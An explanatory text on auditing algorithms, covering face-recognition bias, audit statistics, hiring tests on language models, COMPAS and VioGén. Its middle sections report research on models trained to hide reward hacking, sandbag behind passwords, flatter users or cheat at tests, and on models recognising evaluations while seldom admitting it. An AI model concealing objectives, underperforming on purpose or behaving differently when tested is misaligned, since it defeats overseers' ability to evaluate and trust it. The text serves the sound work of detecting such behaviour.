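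In the best-known example, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a face as male or female. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they assembled a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale.

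The table shows the error rates in April and May 2017.

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the photographs but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. A customer who saw only the first column might have thought all three products were reasonably accurate for everyone.

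The European photographs tended to be of higher quality than the African ones, which could have explained the difference in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while no other group's exceeded 5.7%.

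The photographs showed different people rather than the same face with different skin, so this was not a paired test. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that skin colour may not be the direct cause. It could be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training data.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) report in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies released new versions of their products within seven months of the original audit. When they retested the products in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, where the error rates for the same group were 31.37% and 22.50% respectively.

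The comparison suggests that naming the companies publicly put pressure on them, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so their progress is unknown. The photographs were also available to download by then, so the named companies could have improved their results on them more than on other faces.

### How many queries an audit needs

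For yes-or-no decisions, the demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates an auditor observes, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of queries for each group, then:

gap = *p*₁ − *p*₂

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose an auditor submits 500 applications from each group, and the system selects 150 from the first (30%) and 120 from the second (24%). The gap is 6 percentage points:

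standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.24 × 0.76/500) ≈ 0.028

The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.028, or about 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. The system probably does favour the first group, but the gap could be trivial or serious. The auditor also can't tell whether the system meets the four-fifths rule. The second group's rate is exactly 80% of the first group's in this sample, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 65% to 98%.

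To narrow the margin to 2 points, the auditor needs more queries:

queries per group = 1.96² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76)/0.02² ≈ 3,770

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many. Detecting a large disparity takes far fewer. *Gender Shades* measured IBM's 34.4-point gap in error rates to within about 6 points, using about 270 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

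These calculations depend on the auditor drawing inputs at random from the relevant population. If the test applications do not resemble real ones, running more queries will not correct for that.

An auditor also has to decide which gap to measure. If the inputs resemble real applicants, the parity gap includes the effects of any differences between the groups in qualifications, location or work history. A paired test holds those constant and measures only the system's response to a name or another signal of group membership. A system that ignores names but penalises certain postcodes could pass a paired test and still have a large parity gap.

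### Choosing queries adaptively

An auditor who knows something about how a system works can often avoid sending thousands of random queries. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score exceeds a secret cutoff between 300 and 850. The auditor can query the middle score to learn which half of the range contains the cutoff, then repeat the process on that half. Ten queries are enough to find the cutoff. If the auditor has data on each group's scores, they can then calculate the parity gap.

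Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, extended this idea to more complex systems. They assume that the auditor knows the applicant population and the family of models to which the system belongs. One such family is linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the models in the family that agree with every answer so far.
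2. Calculate the largest and smallest parity gaps among them.
3. If these differ by no more than twice the permitted error, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, choose the query that will leave the least work to do in the worst case, and repeat.

Finding the best query is usually too slow, so practical methods approximate it. According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), Yan and Zhang's software searches for one model with a large gap between groups and another with a small gap, then queries an input on which the two models disagree. The software handles only two groups, which limits its use for audits of race, or of race and gender together.

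The best method can need far fewer queries than random sampling. With random sampling, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. For linear classifiers with *d* features and normally distributed populations, Yan and Zhang proved that the best method needs *d* or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 20 features and an error of 2 percentage points, that is on the order of 20 queries instead of 2,500.

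They also proved that if the family of models is flexible enough, no method can do much better than random sampling in the worst case. This matters for neural networks, which are usually much more flexible than linear classifiers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) adapts the approach to language models by limiting the audit to a fixed pool of texts. The auditor sees only a score for each text, calculates the range of gaps compatible with the scores so far, and uses that range to choose the next texts.

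Yan and Zhang tested their method with 20 to 120 queries on a criminal justice dataset and a dataset of student results. With every number of queries tested, it left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or a standard adaptive method. On average error, the two adaptive methods generally beat random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other.

A narrow range also protects against changes after the audit. If an auditor queries a random half of the people in a group, the company could later switch to a model that gives those people the same answers and everyone else different ones. In Yan and Zhang's example, this could change the parity gap by as much as 50 points. If every model consistent with the audit has nearly the same gap, the company can't change the gap much by switching to another model from the same family. Guaranteeing this can take far more queries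 than accurately estimating the current gap. The guarantee also assumes that the company answered honestly during the audit.

### Hiring tests on language models

Auditors have adapted the paired résumé test to language models that screen job applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They gave each model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

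Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443:

gap = (953 − 443)/24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they are from that:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the gap was 1.82 to 2.43 points, a margin of about 0.3. With the same number of unrelated applicants and selection rates near one half, the margin would have been about 0.9. Pairing improves precision because both candidates in a pair have the same strengths and weaknesses.

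The estimated gap favoured Black candidates in all 13 newer models and was statistically significant in nine, where it ranged from 0.37 to 3.01 points. Seven of the gaps remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align newer models with human values may have caused the reversal. The evidence for a change between generations is limited because the study included only one model from 2023, and auditors cannot tell from outputs alone what developers changed.

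Gao and colleagues asked every question in the same format. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the format could change the result. Lukk had earlier studied charitable aid and found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

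They planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, that many comparisons would produce about two false alarms on average even if no bias existed. After correcting for this, they found no significant differences in any of the 36, and the reversal did not appear.

A test that finds nothing may be too weak, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their method detected them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. With additional hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one Lukk had reported, but they could not rule one out in lending or triage.

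The test's design also affected the rankings. Candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable in size to any demographic difference. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake the effect of listing order for racial bias.

Obvious tests were also uninformative. When four applications differed only in the candidates' names, the models ranked all four equally. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked what such requests were for, the models described them as tests of bias or fairness 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, which they balanced across racial groups so that they could still measure the effect of race.

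Even this careful design produced a misleading result. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points, but the two groups had received different applications in that part of the experiment. When the researchers compared equivalent applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Gao and colleagues measured each model separately with thousands of pairs, and most of the gaps they found were around one percentage point or less. Vohra and Ravikiran used different names and job applications, and combined the results of five models, which can hide differences between the models.

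### Why results can be hard to repeat

Two auditors can run the same test correctly and get different results.

**Unannounced updates.** Sandvig and colleagues observe that online algorithms often change without notice and leave no record of what users saw. Auditors can save the raw outputs with the date and model version, and publish their code and prompts so that others can repeat the test. If they are comparing two groups, they can send queries about both during the same period so that an update doesn't affect only one. Open-weight models are easier to recheck because anyone can keep a copy. If a repeat audit of a commercial product gives different results, the first audit may have been wrong or the company may have changed the system. Raji and Buolamwini could attribute the differences they found to new versions because they reused the photographs from the original audit.

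Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same query can produce different answers. Auditors often set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero. Gao and colleagues treated the resulting answers as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that some randomness can remain. Two of the services they used added randomness that they could not control. Auditors can measure the remaining randomness by repeating each query.

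Repeated queries don't replace a varied sample. Asking about one résumé 100 times shows how consistently the model treats that résumé, not how it treats applicants in general. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem because they used each job posting for four pairs of candidates. To avoid treating those pairs as independent evidence, they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole postings 2,000 times.

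**Personalisation.** A platform may return different results for the same search depending on the user's location, device and history. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that researchers sometimes draw conclusions about personalisation from scraping that does not model user behaviour. Auditors can reduce unwanted variation by running accounts with known histories from the same place at the same time, with identical accounts as a control. New accounts are the easiest for others to recreate, but few real users have an empty history. A crowdsourced panel can show whether the results also hold for real users.

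## Examining a model's internals

An auditor with white-box access can inspect a model's activations, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers. The auditor has to work out what the numbers represent, and then whether they affect the model's answer.

### Four procedures

**Training a probe.** A probe can predict a fact about an input or an answer from the model's activations. The auditor begins with examples whose correct labels are certain, such as true and false statements, and records the activations that each one produces at a chosen layer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

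score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations. Training adjusts *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and *b* so that the scores separate the two labels as well as possible. The finished probe converts the activations for a new statement into a score, and a high score might mean "probably false". The score measures only the distinction the auditor trained the probe on. The auditor holds back some labelled examples from training to check the probe's accuracy.

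An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks the model's activations at each word into a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, which might all concern government regulation, for example. Tlaie and Farrell consider sparse autoencoders one of the most promising techniques and note that researchers have applied them to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences.

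**Tracing an output.** An auditor can use gradients to rank the parts of an input by their influence on the output. If a sensitive attribute such as race consistently ranks high, the model may be discriminating. The auditor can use activation patching to find which part of the model is responsible. This means running two inputs that differ in one detail, copying one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measuring how far the second output moves towards the first. Repeating this for many components shows which ones carry the effect. Attribution patching estimates the same changes with less computation.

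An auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model on worked examples of a task and compare its test results before and after. A large improvement after very few examples suggests that the model already had the ability, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it.

### From correlation to cause

Suppose a probe can predict from a hiring model's activations whether an applicant is a woman. The model has encoded the applicant's gender, perhaps because the résumé mentions a women's football team, but it may not use this information when it scores her. To find out, the auditor has to change something inside the model and see whether her score changes.

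Concept erasure tests whether a model uses a concept, such as gender, by removing information about it from the activations. If the scores change once gender is removed, the model was probably using it. If they stay the same, gender may have had no bearing on the decision, even though the probe had correctly detected it. Neither result is conclusive, because erasing gender may also erase something that overlaps with it, such as occupation, and the model may hold the same information in another layer.

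A probe can also respond to something that was only correlated with the label in its training examples. This may be why the lie-detecting probes that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

An auditor with a fuller theory of how a model produces an answer can test the theory by causal scrubbing. The auditor takes the activations that are irrelevant according to the theory and replaces them with activations from other inputs. If the model's behaviour changes, the theory is incomplete.

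### An auditing game with a hidden objective

Researchers use auditing games to test whether such methods work. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In an influential 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how answers are graded instead of doing what the developer intended. They then trained it to conceal this objective, and four teams of people investigated it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, whereas a successful team had the model's weights and training data.

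The game is good evidence that deeper access helps, but weak evidence for any particular tool. A team with both the weights and the training data could owe its success to either. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result. The researchers could not repeat the game with the same people, because those people already knew the answer.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

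AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of several versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and some gave Anthropic researchers only praise but treated everyone else normally.

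The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the team trained them not to. The milder method used example replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised replies that did. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

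The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the success rates across all 56 models.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
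|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were black-box. Text completion has the model continue a passage outside the usual chat format, a second tool has it write what a user might say next, and prefilling makes it begin its reply with chosen words. Each can bring out material the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant. The tools helped only when a second model generated a varied set of prompts, because the agent rarely used them well on its own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

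Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well, and how much they helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. Against the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

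White-box tools did best on models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On one such model, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools.

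No white-box tool helped with the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent had one of these models write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder concealment training.

The agent did not always reach the right answer when it had good evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty, which adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's activations, was misleading because it led models to report faults they did not have.

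Sheshadri and colleagues' results weaken the case for treating white-box access as the main requirement for finding hidden behaviour, though by less than the table suggests. The agent was a small model with a limited budget, and the researchers expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. The label "black-box" is also generous, because it covers raw text completion and prefilled replies, which companies often don't offer to ordinary chatbot users. An auditor would need the company to allow them. Scoring was lenient too, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas in a real audit a false accusation can be as damaging as a missed fault.

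### When the auditors can raise false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested for false alarms as well as missed faults. A model that sandbags conceals what it can do, so a test of dangerous abilities makes it look safer than it is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers.

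In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. It correctly identified one sandbagger, missed another and wrongly accused all three honest models. It would have classified three models correctly, rather than one, if it had called every model honest.

The blue team relied too heavily on outputs. The red team had made the sandbaggers' poor results look like those of a weaker model, while the honest models' habits looked suspicious. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them. The blue team struggled to decide which readings to trust.

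In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, and the team identified the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the final score was still only two out of five.

An auditor who wants to measure how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune a copy and record the higher score, whatever caused the improvement. That score is not enough evidence to claim that the model was hiding its abilities. For now, the researchers recommend using fine-tuning to measure potential danger. They add that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often any method succeeds.

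### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Critics of these games argue that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small part of a model's internal representations and often leaves traces that researchers can interpret. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which itself measures tools by how much they help an auditing agent, says it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

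Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit, so they varied how the models were trained. Depending on the training, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. Since nobody knows which group most resembles future commercial models, they recommend testing every tool on many kinds of model.

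Taylor and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Their red team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models did not have to plan it in their chain of thought, where the blue team could have read it. A model that developed the strategy by itself might reveal it there. However, fine-tuning may restore the performance of password-locked models more easily than that of models that underperform in pursuit of a goal of their own.

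Varying the planted behaviours does not show whether the results apply to natural ones, because someone deliberately trained the behaviours into every model in both studies. This casts most doubt on the success rates, since a tool that finds 58% of planted behaviours could find far more or far fewer of the faults in a commercial model. The failures are more likely to apply elsewhere, because a probe that flags double negatives as deception is unreliable wherever double negatives occur. The advantage of planted behaviours over natural ones is that researchers know the right answer and can score the auditor.

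### Evaluation awareness

Many models have developed evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are being tested, without anyone deliberately introducing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts resembling real use. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring study also usually recognised the obvious tests of bias.

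Such recognition weakens evidence from behaviour because an auditor wants to know what a model does when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does:

observed rate = 0.80 × 0% + 0.20 × 10% = 2%

The auditor would underestimate the problem by a factor of five, and more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

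Reading what a model writes is a poor way to detect whether it knows it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

The latest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. To look for evaluation awareness in the model's internals, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such influence in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for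 Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

Other researchers have measured the effect, with mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same addition lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

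In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The two studies may be compatible, because the sentence peralice added also hinted at what the test was for. An auditor therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves better when tested.

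*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects this awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it.

With white-box access, an auditor can partly correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Hua and colleagues reported that altering a model's activations could reduce this behaviour and make its outputs more like those in real use. The auditor still needs to check that the alteration has not changed anything else, because steering towards honesty had other effects in AuditBench. Auditors can instead compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but an outside auditor can usually get those records only from the company.

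## Testing a system in the situations where it is used

A model can do well in isolated tests and still cause harm once an organisation starts using it. Someone has to choose the threshold at which a score leads to action, and this choice was disputed when the ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition. Staff then see the result on a screen, often as a single word or number, and decide whether to act on it. The people they assess may also differ from those in the test data.

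Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating did. The developer offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. An auditor who tested that version would not have learned how the county rated women.

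A test of the software reveals more about actual decisions when staff follow its scores closely. Spanish police can raise a VioGén rating but not lower it, and a 2014 study found that they left 95% of ratings unchanged. A test of VioGén is therefore close to a test of the police decision. A test of sentencing software reveals less about sentences, because judges follow the software inconsistently.

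Sometimes nobody has tested a system on the people most at risk. The insurer Zurich has a virtual assistant that estimates customers' age, body mass index and smoking status from their faces to quote for life insurance. Eticas noticed that earlier audits of face recognition had examined gender and skin colour but not disabilities that affect the face. In a pilot using public photographs, Eticas found that face recognition software was worse at classifying the gender, race, age and emotion of people with Down syndrome.

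### Building scenarios

A scenario describes a person, a situation and the decision that follows from the system's output. Auditors can build a set of scenarios in four steps:

1. **Map the people involved.** These include the developer, the organisation that runs the system, the staff who operate it and everyone it affects. Some of those affected never use it, such as the children of a woman who reports violence.
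2. **Trace how an output becomes a decision.** The auditor finds out who enters the data, what the screen shows, who can change the result and what happens next.
3. **Choose ordinary and worst-case situations.** Ordinary ones show how the system usually performs. Worst-case ones combine conditions that make errors more likely or more costly.
4. **Compare predictions with an independent record.** Court files, hospital records or a later investigation can show what actually happened.

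The table applies the first three steps to VioGén and lists possible evidence for the fourth. The situations come mainly from interviews that Eticas commissioned with women whom police had assessed.

| Stage | Ordinary situation | Worst case | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting violence | Police accept the complaint | An officer sends the woman away | Interviews |
| Answering the questions | She understands them and remembers the events | She is in shock after an attack | A second interview some days later |
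| Reviewing the rating | The officer compares it with her account | An overworked officer accepts it unread | Records of changed ratings |
| Protection | Police measures match the danger | A low rating leaves her without protection | Later police, hospital and homicide records |

The fourth step is the hardest because the decision can change the outcome. If police protect a woman and nobody attacks her again, the rating may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked. An outcome record also shows only that an error occurred, not where the process went wrong. Eticas therefore recommends combining such comparisons with interviews, which can reveal this but rarely settle whether the software is biased.

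### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

ProPublica filed a request under Florida's strong open-records laws and obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release. The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

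ProPublica also had to define reoffending. The developer, Northpointe, had told its customers that the score predicted a new offence within two years, so ProPublica counted new arrests in that period and left out minor matters such as traffic tickets. This tested the score against Northpointe's own claim.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above, which the company labels medium or high, as "higher risk". The table gives the results for the two largest groups.

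| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, now called Equivant, analyzed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same chance of reoffending for either group, so a judge had no reason to read the rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

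Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why their measures conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. With the base rates in the table, the false positive rates have to differ:

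Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 ≈ 45%

White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.65 ≈ 28%

A court could set a different cutoff for each group to bring the error rates closer together, but the same rating would then mean different things for the two groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. The first of their three conditions is that the score is calibrated in each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of reoffending do reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or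 the score predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of these is approximately true. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

These results weaken ProPublica's case that unequal error rates show a defect in the software, because any imperfect score that satisfied Northpointe's measure would have produced them. They don't show that the errors are acceptable. Chouldechova points out that the effect of the errors depends on what a high rating leads to. If it leads to detention or a longer sentence, the harm falls more heavily on Black defendants who would not have reoffended. If it leads to extra support, a false positive may benefit the defendant. An auditor therefore has to know how a court uses the score before deciding which measure of fairness matters most.

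The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, which depend on where and whom officers choose to police as well as on who commits crimes. If officers are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants offend.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find a mistake in it. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had excluded people they could not follow for two years, but had mistakenly kept 998 who had reoffended. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the table above overstates both the base rates and the predictive values. ProPublica's main finding survived, because the false negative rates barely change and the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend,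 do not change.

The study compared scores with later arrests but did not measure what judges did with the scores, so it cannot show how many people stayed in jail because of a false positive. To find that out, an auditor would need the release decisions and an estimate of what each judge would have decided without the score.

### VioGén and the women missing from the data

Eticas had no scores from VioGén. It had first contacted Spain's interior ministry in 2018 and obtained a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. It later offered to audit the system confidentially and free of charge. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officials received its suggestions well but took no action. Published studies of the system's accuracy came mostly from researchers who had helped develop it.

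When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weights of those present and converts the total into one of five ratings, from "unappreciated" (no risk detected) to "extreme". The rating determines what protection she receives and how soon the police reassess her risk. At the time of the audit, they reassessed extreme cases within 72 hours and low-risk cases every 60 days.

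That interval can matter. In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and that her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also says the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Her death shows that a low rating can be disastrously wrong, but one case can't show how often this happens.

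**The homicide record.** To look for a pattern, Eticas used the public homicide register, which the body that governs Spain's judges keeps. It selected deaths between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. In 126 of these cases the woman had previously reported violence to the police, and 55 of those women had received a protection order. Eticas used the orders to calculate recall, the share of real cases that a system detects:

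recall = 55/(55 + 71) ≈ 44%

This figure is weak evidence about the algorithm. Judges grant protection orders, and the register does not record VioGén ratings, so whether a woman received an order does not show how VioGén rated her. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect the effects of the whole system, including the judge's decision, yet elsewhere it describes all 71 women without orders as having had low or "unappreciated" ratings.

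The register also leaves out every woman whom protection saved. If police recognised the danger to 60 of 100 women who would die without help, and protection saved 40 of those 60, the register would contain 20 protected women and 40 unprotected ones. Recall calculated from the register would be 33%, although the system had identified 60% of the women in danger.

In Eticas's most striking finding, only 6 of 21 women without children (29%) had received an order, compared with 48 of 100 mothers (48%). Eticas reported the difference as 44%, because it divided the gap of 19 percentage points by the overall recall, and concluded that the system "systematically" gave women without children lower ratings. But with so few women in one group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 41 points, so chance could explain it. The finding justifies asking for the ministry's data, but it is too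 weak to support a conclusion about the ratings.

Eticas found better evidence in a study by one of VioGén's developers, which explained how the team had set the cutoffs between the five risk ratings. The team wanted few dangerous cases in the lowest band, most of the serious ones at medium or above, and the number of women in each band to be proportional to the resources available to protect them. A woman's rating therefore depended partly on police capacity, and she would not have known this from a label such as "low risk".

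Eticas goes further and says the system gives only as many "extreme" ratings as police resources allow. The developer's study supports the weaker claim that resources influenced where the team set the cutoffs. A budget cut would not change anyone's rating until somebody moved the cutoffs. The share of active cases rated medium or above also rose from 5.8% in 2015 to 12.9% in 2021, which a fixed quota would not have allowed.

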